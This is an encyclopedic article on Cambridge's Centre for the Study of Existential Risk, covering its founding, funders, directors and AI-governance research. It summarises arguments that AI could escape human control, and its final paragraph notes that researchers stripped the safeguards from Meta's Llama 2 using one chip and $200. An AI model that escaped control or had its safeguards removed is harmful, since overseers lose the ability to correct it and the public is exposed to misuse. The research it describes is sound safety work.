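# The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge: history, AI research and influence

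## How the centre was founded and what its founders wanted from it

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge investigates threats that could wipe out the human species or bring down civilisation. Three people founded it in 2012: Huw Price, then the university's Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy; Martin Rees, a cosmologist, Britain's Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society; and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian software engineer who had helped to create Skype. A conversation about artificial intelligence led to the project, and AI has been one of the centre's subjects from the start, alongside biology, climate and the environment. The founders agreed that these risks should be studied at a great university, but agreed less on the centre's purpose. Tallinn later recalled three different visions: a centre with strong links to the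 British government, one that would give the topic more weight in the world, and one for deep academic research.

### What existential risk means, and why so few academics studied it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's first executive director, defined it similarly in an interview for Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*. His examples were an asteroid strike like the one that killed the dinosaurs, and a nuclear war that leaves the planet too damaged for survivors to rebuild civilisation. CSER's *About us* describes it more briefly as extinction or civilisational collapse.

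Global catastrophic risk is a wider term that covers any risk of very great worldwide harm, whether or not it threatens human survival. At a CSER seminar in 2015, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch warned that a flu virus escaping from a laboratory could kill more than a billion people (Hebden, 2015, *Playing with Technological Dominoes*). Most of humanity would survive even that. The distinction matters most to people who care about future generations, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

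At first the founders defined existential risk more narrowly. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay for the *New York Times*, Price (2013) used the term roughly for risks that are "our fault" because they arise from human technology. He granted that asteroids and giant volcanoes could also wipe out humanity, but wrote that scientists had studied them fairly well and that the danger was arguably smaller. He thought technological risks might be higher, and noted that they were changing quickly and had hardly any scholars working on them.

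Price attributed the shortage of researchers studying these risks to concerns about reputation. Some of the possibilities sound like science fiction, and when the University of Cambridge announced the project, he called it "an additional danger" if such "sociological reasons" kept them out of serious research. Much later, in *Calling Attention to Elephants* (2024), Price argued that science is conservative. Researchers feel strong pressure to stay within their field's accepted framework, while work on novel catastrophes has little data and involves a lot of speculation. This usually does no lasting harm, because good fringe ideas are eventually accepted, but for an extinction-level risk, acceptance may come too late. The worse the possible outcome, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can responsibly ignore it.

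The principle is sound, but it doesn't help much in choosing among fringe ideas. Price concedes that far more of them fail than succeed. He has also used the same reasoning to argue for a second look at cold fusion, the disputed 1989 claim that a tabletop experiment had produced nuclear reactions.

### From a taxi to an announcement

Rees had worried publicly about the end of civilisation for years. In his 2003 book *Our Final Century* (*Our Final Hour* in the United States), he put the chance of it happening this century as high as 50:50, according to Whitehead's *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind*. His work focused mostly on biotechnology.

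Tallinn was worried about AI, and on 30 August 2011 he told a conference in Copenhagen that machines superior to humans would wipe us out. A physicist in the audience described the warning, with some amusement, in Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). Price was at the same conference, on his way from Sydney to his new chair in Cambridge. He shared a taxi with Tallinn and asked what he did. Tallinn said that he invested in start-ups and spent much of his time trying to get people to think about the risks of AI. He also said he thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price had met the idea before, but never in someone "with his feet so firmly on the ground" in the computer industry, as he recalled in the Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy's *Philosophy at Cambridge* (2020).

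Two weeks later Price was passing through the city of Tallinn and they talked again. By then he had thought of Rees, whom he knew from the philosophy of cosmology, and he described himself as the "catalyst" between the two men. With Rees's encouragement, he arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture at Cambridge, *The intelligence stairway*, hosted by the university's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) on 1 February 2012. Some CSaP staff found the topic too "way out" for a Distinguished Lecture. The visit brought the three founders together, and according to Hebden they agreed then to set up a centre. Its website went live in June. The university's announcement on 25 November described a centre that the three had come together "to propose".

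### The founders' case for studying AI

Price and Tallinn published their argument in The Conversation in August 2012, in *Artificial intelligence*, an article on whether people can keep AI "in the box". They first argue that nature has already produced human-level intelligence in something the size of a skull, so a sceptic who thinks machines can never reach that level needs to explain why human engineers cannot do the same. They then point out that computing power was doubling every two years and that programs were overtaking people at one narrow task after another, from chess to face recognition. Since the human level is fixed, the rising curve of machine ability and the horizontal line of human ability "seem destined to intersect".

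Most of those narrow tasks are harmless to hand over to computers, but handing over programming is dangerous. Once computers program better than people do, they can design their own successors, and technological progress runs at the speed of computers rather than human thought. The statistician I. J. Good had called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

Price and Tallinn argued that humans care about love, happiness and survival because of an evolutionary history that machines do not share. They saw no reason to expect an intelligent machine to care about us, or to be hostile, since hostility is an animal emotion too. They compared our position to that of gorillas, which people are driving towards extinction, mostly without meaning them any harm, by controlling the environment in ways that suit people.

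The two could not say how soon any of this might happen, though they cited estimates pointing to the middle of this century. Because of this uncertainty, they argued that AI deserved the same caution police show when they send an expensive robot to inspect a suspicious package, even though very few such packages are bombs.

In his *New York Times* essay five months later, Price responded to three objections. Some people complained that nobody can define intelligence, and he replied that what matters is what it does, which is to control the environment. Others claimed that computers will always lack something human, such as a sense of the sublime. He answered that a machine could do enormous damage without it; an automated furniture factory would not need to do philosophy to seize the resources people live on. Others pointed to AI's poor record, and he asked them at which rung of the evolutionary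 ladder, fish or early mammal, biology does something that no machine could do. He also said he had not seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi.

Some steps in the argument are stronger than others. The existence proof is hard to resist, and so is Price's question about the ladder. The crossing lines are weaker, because Moore's law measures computing power and the two men admitted that they did not know how far that was from human thought. The step about values shows only that a machine would not share ours by default. Engineers might manage to build in the right ones, and much of the research that Price and Tallinn wanted was on whether they could. The argument therefore supports studying the problem, but it does not establish how likely disaster is or how the danger ranks against others. Price mentioned a Cambridge zoologist who feared designer bacteria far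 more and thought AI risk far-fetched. The suspicious-package rule cannot settle that disagreement, because it requires inspecting every package.

Journalists mostly skipped the argument and focused on the robots. BBC News' *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* carried a picture from *The Terminator*. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) picked up the BBC's story and added "believe it or not". In *Robot uprising to be studied*, the newspaper columnist Hill found three of the listed dangers reasonable but wondered whether the robots were science fiction, mild paranoia or something ruder. Other coverage was more sober. Coghlan's *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (2012) listed runaway robots alongside nuclear war, engineered plagues and climate change, and net.wars' *Robot wars* (2012) welcomed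 the project but noted that everyone had focused on one of several threats.

The ridicule supports what Price had said about reputation, but it is weak evidence about the risk because the mockers gave hardly any reasons. Journalists were only partly responsible for the fixation on AI, since the university's own announcement opened with Good's ultra-intelligent machine and was mostly about AI.

### A name and famous backers, but no premises

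For nearly three years after that, the centre was mainly a website, a list of advisers and a series of events. In April 2015 Hebden wrote that CSER "isn't really there", at least as a physical place. By 2014 it had 26 advisers, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, the economist Partha Dasgupta and the geneticist George Church. Price told Hebden that the founders had picked very well-respected people to counter any impression of "flakiness". Ó hÉigeartaigh, who joined in November 2012 to build up the organisation, pointed out that having distinguished advisers brought no money from the university. A donation from Tallinn got the centre started, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*.

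That spring, with grants secured, Ó hÉigeartaigh advertised for up to four postdoctoral researchers and announced a move to "full research operations". The first researcher started in September 2015. The University of Cambridge (2015) still described CSER then as an "initiative" housed in its humanities research centre, CRASSH.

This is why dates for the centre's founding differ. CSER itself uses 2012, when it had its name, website and public launch. However, it celebrated its tenth anniversary in 2021, ten years after the taxi ride. Its first research staff started in 2015, which is the fairer date for judging its research output because it had almost no researchers before then.

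Growth was quick once it began. The team went from one researcher to eight between September 2015 and August 2016, reported Ó hÉigeartaigh (2016), in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update*, and it had already spun off a second centre, on AI alone. Of the ten priority research areas he listed, two were about AI by name: decision theory for advanced systems, and milestones in AI progress. The others included biosecurity, population ethics, disaster law, climate indicators and ways of scanning the horizon for new threats. CSER later sorted its work under four headings, which appear in its *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report*:

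- global catastrophic biological risks
- extreme risks and the global environment
- risks from artificial intelligence
- managing extreme technological risks, which covers methods common to all of them.

Rees had a hand in this breadth. Hebden credits his influence for the centre's early move into synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering.

### Three shortages and three aims

At the anniversary panel in 2021, Tallinn said the field had been short of funding, talent and reputation ten years before. Academics needed to see all three before they would feel confident enough to "bet" on the subject, as CSER (2021) summarised his view. Each shortage made the others worse, because able people avoid a topic that their colleagues laugh at, funders hesitate to back a field without able people, and a field with neither continues to look unserious. By 2021 Tallinn thought that reputation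 had improved greatly, helped by the words "Cambridge University" and "existential risk" in one centre's title. He thought funding was improving too, but that the field still needed more "research muscle".

He recalled the three visions on the same occasion. CSER did not record which founder held which vision, and their public remarks do not clearly match each founder to one. Rees has long pressed Cambridge to engage with big policy questions, yet he also told Hebden that much awareness-raising remained to be done. Price spoke to Hebden of writing a "manual" for managing these risks, which sounds like a research programme. Elsewhere he described CSER's role as a "reputational counterweight", which is closer to raising the topic's standing.

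There is a good case for each aim. Governments can fund, regulate and negotiate, and a university cannot, so a finding that never reaches an official may not reduce any risk. Rees argued that Cambridge has the resources to convene experts and bring scientific rigour to policy, and should contribute. Raising the topic's standing matters because a dozen researchers in Cambridge can study only so much, but if they make the subject respectable, hundreds elsewhere can take it up. Both of these aims depend on deep research. Advice to ministers is only as good as the knowledge behind it, and in 2012 the founders themselves were saying that nobody knew enough to estimate the risks.

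Publicity could also hurt the research. Lalitha Sundaram, a synthetic biologist and one of CSER's earliest postdocs, recalled press articles from her first week about "supermen saving the world" and a top-ten list of risks. They had little in common with the rigorous discussions inside the centre, and she worried that people would dismiss the centre as doom-mongering or a vanity project.

CSER says it has tried to combine the three visions in its mission, which is to study existential risks, develop strategies to reduce them and foster a global community of people working on them. Finding time for all three is harder. The 2021 panel acknowledged a "slight time tradeoff" between standard academic work, such as writing and teaching, and influencing policy. The tradeoff seems larger for a junior researcher on a time-limited grant, who gives up a month of writing for every month spent briefing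 officials and will probably need publications to get the next job. The panel asked how many of CSER's researchers wanted to be professors and how many would rather work in governments or charities. It suggested that some might specialise in academic or policy work and keep collaborating, as in engineering, where people who build machines earn as much respect as people who publish papers.

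## Funding, directors and place within the University of Cambridge

Gifts and fixed-term grants have paid for most of CSER's work, and the centre spent its first years looking for them. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, Tallinn gave close to $200,000 at the start. Further gifts came from Matt Wage, who worked in finance and was active in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good, and from Victoria Elenowitz, who ran an investment fund in New York. Their gifts went towards workshops, lectures, publicity and applications for larger grants. CSER reported that the European Research Council had already rejected one application in the final round, despite ranking it highly.

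The Templeton World Charity Foundation ended CSER's shortage of funds in October 2015 with a grant of $2.7 million over three years, a month after the first postdoctoral researcher arrived. Price directed the project it funded, and Rees directed the project that followed. The foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* describes this second project as an attempt to forecast global risks, design policies for managing them and build a community of people who would use the results. CSER also had a five-year grant for 2019 to 2024 from the Isaac Newton Trust, a charity that supports research at Cambridge, and other donors matched it. CSER's *Fundraising Success* presented this as the end of the centre's time as a "start-up".

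Tallinn has continued to give, mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). In the fund's grant rounds, invited advisers score the applications, and the donors decide how much weight to give each adviser's scores. The *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $20,000 for CSER from Tallinn and $50,000 from the fund itself. Tallinn's figure was much higher in the *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists no grant to CSER itself, but it shows Tallinn's money going to AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), a programme on advanced AI that CSER shares with another Cambridge centre.

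The largest recent gift, $1 million, came from the Future of Life Institute, an American charity concerned with AI and other extreme risks, which Tallinn also co-founded. The gift mainly paid for a director, according to the institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023).

| Donor | Year | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | 2012 | Close to $200,000 | Starting the centre |
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | 2015–2018 | $2,744,668 | Managing Extreme Technological Risk |
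| Isaac Newton Trust | 2019–2024 | Not stated | Research programmes, with matching gifts |
| Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Late 2019 | $70,000 | General support |
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | 2019–2022 | $1,606,435 | A Science of Global Risk |
| Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | First half of 2021 | $182,000 | $145,000 for general support, $37,000 for a collaboration with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative |
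| Future of Life Institute | By July 2023 | $1,000,000 | A five-year director's post and the centre's wider work |
| Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2024 | $280,000 | AI:FAR, not CSER as a whole |

The fund's figures are recommendations, and it warned that some grants might not go ahead. Tallinn may also have given in rounds missing from the table. Even so, the two Templeton grants total about $4.35 million, more than ten times the roughly $400,000 the table lists from Tallinn to CSER itself.

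### What short grants mean for staff

A university can employ a researcher on a three-year grant for about three years, after which the researcher has to leave unless a new grant is in place. CSER's two Templeton grants were fourteen months apart, with a gap from October 2018 to the end of November 2019, and other donors had to cover any salaries that continued during that time.

In January 2025 CSER's staff page listed nine research associates and senior research associates, and twenty former ones under "Alumni". The centre has therefore often had to replace the people who knew its subject best. Money may not have been the reason they left, since postdoctoral researchers move on everywhere and some of the twenty will have left for better jobs. Fourteen of the twenty kept a title as research affiliates, which probably preserves some collaboration.

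Raising small sums also takes time. In 2021 a fund run by effective altruists granted $6,917 for a research assistant to help two of CSER's AI researchers (EA Funds, *May 2021*, 2021). A department with a steady budget could probably have paid for this without asking an outside committee.

### Who has led the centre

Price led the academic side of the centre at first, while Ó hÉigeartaigh ran it as executive director. When Price became head of a new centre on AI in 2016, Ó hÉigeartaigh stayed at CSER. Around 2019 he handed the executive post to Catherine Rhodes, became co-director and took charge of AI:FAR. CSER said it made the change because its research portfolio had grown. Rhodes also took on a biosecurity collaboration with St Catharine's College. She later left the executive post, and by the spring of 2023 Ó hÉigeartaigh was back as interim director.

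His successor, Matthew Connelly, came from outside the field's usual circles. He was a historian at Columbia University in New York who had run a research programme on planetary threats and used data science to study government secrecy. In CSER's announcement (2023), Rees welcomed a director who was both "an eminent historian" and practically involved in policy. Connelly started in July 2023. Money from the Future of Life Institute had allowed CSER to offer him five years, and according to the charity's grant record, CSER could not have recruited a director of his calibre without it.

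Connelly stayed about a year and a half. Columbia offered him the post of vice dean for AI initiatives, and in November 2024 CSER advertised for a replacement. The post described in CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) had much weaker terms than Connelly's. It was for one year "in the first instance", full-time or part-time, and could be filled by secondment from another employer. The new director was to raise funds, oversee research and "secure longevity for the Centre within the University".

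S. M. Amadae took over as director in March 2025. She is a political scientist at the University of Helsinki who works on nuclear war, collective action and the effect of AI on people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. She had been a research affiliate of the centre and had written about machine learning and nuclear weapons with its researcher Shahar Avin, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. The institute's *Professor S. M. Amadae* still listed her as director in mid-2026.

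That is longer than the advertised year, so the university must have extended the arrangement, though not necessarily into a permanent job. Her biography describes her as tenured in Helsinki, which would fit a secondment. It also gives her title as "Professor of International and Global History", but that was Connelly's title at Columbia and seems to be left over from his entry, so it is weak evidence that Cambridge has given her a chair.

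### Why a degree course matters to the director's job

The 2024 advertisement made a permanent directorship conditional on the success of a new master's degree, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience. CSER did not explain why, but the reason was probably financial. A permanent professor needs funding for perhaps twenty years, and no donor in the table promised more than five, whereas a degree brings in student fees every year. A degree also needs people to teach and examine it, which gives a faculty more reason to keep posts than a research grant alone would.

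The first students arrived in October 2025, so a one-year directorship that began in March 2025 would end about halfway through their course. By then the university could count applicants, but it could not yet know how a full year had gone. That alone would be a reason to extend the post before deciding its future.

Tying the job to the degree could harm the research, because staff who design lectures and supervise dissertations have less time to write papers and work with officials. Strong recruitment to the course is also not necessarily evidence of good work on extinction. Still, a subject usually becomes a lasting part of a university through teaching, and CSER had spent ten years trying to establish itself by other means.

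### How an AI centre grew out of CSER

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) is CSER's first spin-off. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, committed £10 million to it, more than five times CSER's first Templeton grant at the exchange rate of the time. The centre opened the next year with Price as its head. Cambridge shared the project with Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley.

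CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) had many people in common. Price led both in turn, Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to set up CFI while running CSER, and Tallinn is listed on CFI's people pages. CSER studies catastrophes from any source, including volcanoes and engineered diseases, while CFI studies only AI, covering its ordinary effects as well as its extreme ones. CFI has programmes on trust, justice, the stories people tell about intelligent machines, and the nature of intelligence in animals and computers. Its stated mission is to help people make the best of AI's opportunities.

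CSER's founders had wanted to make the subject respectable, and a large grant from an established British trust is good evidence that they had begun to succeed. But the grant also meant that CSER, which had grown out of a conversation about AI, no longer had the university's main budget for studying AI.

### Joining a larger institute

On 21 November 2023 the university put CSER and CFI under a new Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH), together with the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, which builds and studies AI systems. ITH belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities. Its first director was Stephen Cave, a philosopher from CFI. In *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, the university promised shared research on the misuse of generative AI and lessons from Covid-19, and more master's and doctoral programmes.

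Each centre kept its name and its own head. The clearest changes were in administration. The three centres share an address at 16 Mill Lane and an institute manager, and CSER's co-ordinator became deputy manager of the whole institute. The merger probably helped with teaching too, because CFI was already in the fourth year of running a master's course on AI ethics, and CSER could learn from people who had taken a degree through the university's approval process. A place in a permanent institute was also a step up from 2015, when CSER was an "initiative" inside a humanities research centre. The merger did not bring a permanent director, as the 2024 advertisement showed a year later.

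Two of the three centres work only on AI, so CSER houses the institute's work on other subjects. CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023) highlighted Connelly's planned book on war, pestilence, famine and death, whose subjects include nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

AI:FAR still belongs to both CSER and CFI, although its programme director, Ó hÉigeartaigh, is no longer on CSER's staff. Official pages have described this arrangement in ways that seem to conflict. CSER's staff page of January 2025 listed him among the alumni, while giving his job as programme director of AI:FAR. Three months later a conference biography, SCAI's *Seán Ó HÉIGEARTAIGH* (2025), called the programme a joint venture of CSER and CFI, but its heading wrongly made him CSER's director. CSaP's *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* lists him as a research affiliate of CSER. The programme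 can also attract its own funding. Tallinn's 2024 grant for it went to the University of Cambridge and named AI:FAR as its purpose, whereas his earlier gifts had named CSER.

### Do the donors shape the research?

*Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer of the University of Oxford and Luke Kemp, then a researcher at CSER, set off the best-known dispute about this. Cremer and Kemp mainly argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. This approach combines the beliefs that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, that the best world is the one with the largest total of wellbeing, and that effects on the very distant future matter most. On this view, a comfortable civilisation that never spread or advanced much further would count as an existential catastrophe.

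Few people hold all three beliefs. Cremer and Kemp object that a small, unrepresentative group uses them to rank dangers and recommend policies for everybody. They also fear that astronomical stakes could seem to justify extreme measures, such as mass surveillance. They want researchers to study how humanity might die out separately from what kind of future would be best, to draw more on established methods of risk assessment, and to put policy proposals through democratic debate.

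In an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum to accompany the paper, Cremer reported that some senior scholars had urged her and her co-author not to publish, mostly because they feared that funders would turn against them and their institutions. She called for research groups to depend less on effective altruists and technology billionaires. Some readers replied that the paper grouped thinkers who disagree with one another under a single label, and that reviewers might have disliked its quality rather than its conclusions. Others thought that funders would be glad to pay for good criticism.

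Part of the paper's argument applies less to CSER than to some other groups, because people can want to prevent extinction or collapse, the two outcomes in CSER's definition, without believing in a technological utopia. The point about funding is more serious. Scholars who fear losing a grant may keep quiet about their views without any donor threatening them, leaving no evidence of pressure from donors. Cremer's account is good evidence that this fear existed, but it does not show that funders would have withdrawn grants.

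Later events at CSER count somewhat against the fear. Kemp stayed on, and in 2022 he led *Climate Endgame*, a paper on catastrophic climate change. The Future of Life Institute, a charity best known for its warnings about AI, gave the centre its largest recent gift, $1 million, after one of the centre's researchers had publicly attacked the field's assumptions. In its record of the grant, the charity cites *Climate Endgame* and a paper on volcanic eruptions with approval. The money also helped to hire a historian whose interests ranged from nuclear war to pandemics, which suggests that the charity was not trying to turn CSER into an AI institute.

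Donors seem to have more influence over which groups grow than over what those groups conclude. In the 2021 round, CSER received $145,000 from Tallinn, while David Krueger's research group at Cambridge, a new laboratory for technical work on AI safety, received $1 million. The parliamentary group for future generations, which CSER had helped to found, received $171,000. Such choices affect the balance of research in Cambridge even if they don't change what CSER writes. Tallinn shares these decisions with advisers, who score the applications, but he sets the weights and can adjust the final amounts. In 2024 the six advisers on the fund's main track gave AI:FAR nothing, and most of its $280,000 came from a separate panel of three that considered fairness.

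Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, the London AI company that Google later bought, and CFI's page on him says he was also a DeepMind director. Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk* also describes an early investment in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He may therefore gain from the success of companies whose products CSER's researchers assess, and from rules that burden their competitors more than them. However, his public warnings that the technology might kill everyone suggest that he doesn't care only about his shares. Fortune (2020) traces his alarm to what he saw as an investor in DeepMind.

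Tallinn's warnings and shares do not show that he has interfered with any of CSER's findings. He sits on the centre's advisory board, which had fifteen members in January 2025, and in 2019 the centre was sending its progress reports to a separate management board (CSER 2019). But CSER's disclosure of his investments is weak. Its biography page, *Jaan Tallinn*, calls him "an active angel investor" and names Skype and Kazaa, but not DeepMind or Anthropic. Readers judging CSER's work on AI companies should be able to learn there that one of its founders and donors has invested in two of them.

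## Research on artificial intelligence and its governance

CSER's founders feared machines that would outgrow human control, but the centre's best-known AI papers are mostly about criminals who might misuse AI, companies and governments rushing to build it, and outsiders trying to check developers' claims. CSER's researchers wrote these papers with colleagues elsewhere, often at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), CFI or AI companies.

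### Deliberate misuse

In February 2017 Shahar Avin of CSER and Miles Brundage of FHI chaired a two-day workshop in Oxford on "bad actor risks". The participants included specialists in AI, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counter-terrorism. On the first day they heard talks on neglected risks, then discussed possible attacks and defences in small groups. Some returned the next day to vote on which defences seemed useful and practical. The organisers sent a draft report to all the participants and to other experts. A year after the workshop, the report came out as *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018).

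They considered only deliberate attacks, using technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years, and sorted them into three domains:

- Digital security covers automated hacking, and fraudulent messages tailored to each victim.
- Physical security covers attacks with drones, or on machines such as self-driving cars.
- Political security covers mass surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video.

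In each domain, AI can do work that used to need skilled people. More people can then carry out attacks, and they can attack more often and choose from more targets. Some attacks become possible for the first time, and some become harder to trace.

The report's four main recommendations are that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, that researchers consider misuse when choosing projects, that the field borrow good practice from computer security, and that more kinds of expert join the discussion. Its ideas about publication are more specific. A laboratory can release anything from a vague description to a finished model with instructions. The less it releases, the more skill a criminal needs to copy the work, but honest researchers also get less to work with. One compromise is to keep the model on the provider's computers and let customers use it under conditions, which is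 now how companies usually sell their strongest models. This arrangement also gives the provider more power, and some people at the workshop thought such concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI, although it fell outside the report's scope.

A workshop like this is useful for identifying dangers that no single specialist would think of, but it is a poor way to estimate how likely they are. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that many of their worries about cyberattacks were hypothetical, and they left open whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run.

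### Races and talk of races

The 2018 report excluded unintended harms, such as those caused by rivals neglecting safety to stay ahead of each other. Cave, who was then running CFI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was running CSER, examined that problem in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the risks of describing AI development as a race from the risks of an actual race. The dangers they considered included corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict.

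If officials wrongly tell a minister that a rival country is two years from a decisive breakthrough in AI, when the rival has no such project, the minister may cancel a six-month safety test and stop sharing safety research. Talk of a race has then done damage before any race exists. If the rival notices the hurry and starts its own project, the race becomes real, and each side has a reason to skip tests that both would prefer to run. Better intelligence could have prevented the first mistake, but it can't end the race, because each government is now right that the other is racing. They need an agreement and a way to check that both are keeping it.

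The paper shared a prize for best paper at an AI ethics conference. According to CSER's *Best Paper Award*, the sponsor was the Partnership on AI, an organisation of leading AI companies, including some whose rivalry the paper discussed. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) drew on the distinction but held that, in practice, an AI race had long been under way.

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 as director of AI:FAR, so this later work is better credited to that programme than to CSER. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a longer passage that makes a similar case. According to the passage, a race needs at least two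 competitors who are trying to win, the strong version of the story is almost exclusively Western, many of the people who spread the story profit from it, and the race to human-level AI is mainly between American companies.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also worked with three co-authors on how technology companies spread the idea of an AI race. One co-author used their research for *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer that describes how the companies promoted the idea in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes an essay against AI safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI.

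The companies' motives don't settle whether China is racing, because a claim can be true even if it benefits the people making it. Chinese officials' statements about AI are better evidence, though governments can compete without announcing it. In 2018 Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had themselves cited China's ambition for global leadership in AI as a real change of strategy. The two positions are compatible if China wants to lead an industry but isn't trying to reach superintelligence first. That is a narrower claim than saying there is no race, and it could stop being true if Chinese leaders came to believe the American account of a race.

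### Checking what developers claim

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) looked for ways to check whether AI companies act on what they say about safety. Many companies had published ethical principles, but outsiders could rarely find out whether they followed them. A company that takes time over safety can lose ground to competitors that only claim to. The paper gives the example of air passengers, who rely on the laws, institutions and technology behind aircraft safety rather than on manufacturers' advertising.

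The paper calls for "verifiable claims", meaning statements that could turn out to be false and that people can test against evidence. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to test, whereas "independent auditors examined this system before release" is not. The ten recommendations come under three headings:

- **Institutions:** independent audits; "red teams" that attack a system to find its weaknesses; rewards for people who report bias or safety flaws; and sharing information about accidents.
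- **Software:** records of how developers built and used a system; research on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model; and methods of training on personal data without exposing it.
- **Hardware:** chips with built-in security features; precise measurement of the computing power that a project uses; and public money for academics' computing.

An investigator could use the records to trace the steps that led to a self-driving car crash. Academics need the money because they can't check a company's claims about a very large model unless they can afford to run similar experiments.

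Brundage and colleagues accept that some important claims cannot be checked, and that governments and standards bodies would still have to give companies reasons to behave well. Yet only one recommendation is addressed specifically to government, and it concerns computing power for academics. Brundage had moved to OpenAI by then, and other authors worked there or at Google and Intel. These authors knew what was technically feasible, but they were also helping to choose checks on their own employers.

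### Intelligence Rising

Avin and two FHI colleagues first tried out a role-play about AI strategy in 2017, and it grew into a game called Intelligence Rising. Players form four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among branches of a "technology tree", a chart showing which advances depend on others. Teams choose without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep their moves secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, considering each team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power, and sometimes rolls a die to settle the outcome. Each team has its own conditions for victory, and it is possible for all four to lose.

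Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. They used a small structured expert elicitation, a method designed to limit bias when combining judgements. The three facilitators each listed what they had noticed, and a fourth author, who had not run the games, helped them group their answers.

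They found twelve recurring patterns. Companies told governments that they cared about safety but often neglected it in private. Spying was widespread, and teams that had played well sometimes found near the end that a rival had stolen their work. Companies usually sided with their own governments, which left an American bloc facing a Chinese one. When one bloc was close to building the most advanced AI, the other often attacked because it feared that the winner would impose its values permanently. This happened even when the leading bloc had worked hard on safety. Good endings almost always required coordination, and a pause before human-level AI often helped. Over the years the facilitators became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, provided that a treaty protected the independence of Western states.

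A game can show that each step on a path to war makes sense to the people taking it, but not how likely that path is. Because the rules of this one set rival teams after the same technology, the frequent races are weak evidence that real governments would race. The players were mostly Europeans and Americans, and nobody knows how well they imitated Chinese leaders. The same three people designed the game, refereed it and interpreted the results, and they had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and also that they concentrated on big companies and missed the importance of start-ups. To shake players' assumptions, they made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, but by 2024 the faster pace looked more accurate than their own estimates.

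The game is in some tension with Ó hÉigeartaigh's warnings about race rhetoric. A player who has watched several races end in war may come away either keen to cooperate or determined to win. The facilitators thought players gained humility and a better understanding of other countries' motives, but they based this only on talking to players during and just after games.

### Computer chips as a point of control

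*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms because they are physical objects that few companies know how to make, whereas anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it and send it across the world. Training a leading model is hard to hide because it takes thousands of chips and a large amount of electricity. Officials can count chips, sellers can refuse to supply them, and a handful of firms dominate the main steps in their production.

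A government could use these properties to see who can build powerful AI, for example through an international register of chips. It could direct computing power towards beneficial projects. It could also enforce rules, perhaps by requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. The authors disagreed about which of these measures would be desirable.

They also explain why control through chips could weaken. Every year, algorithms need fewer calculations to reach a given level of ability, and each calculation gets cheaper. The richest developers will probably still build the strongest models, so governments could keep regulating those, but abilities that are rare today will spread. Some dangerous models may never need much computing. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the computing used for a model like GPT-4. AI's role in biological weapons,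 the subject of the March 2026 paper *A Labour of Harm*, is therefore hard to address with chip controls. Safeguards can also be removed after training, as researchers did with Meta's Llama 2 chat model using one chip and $200.

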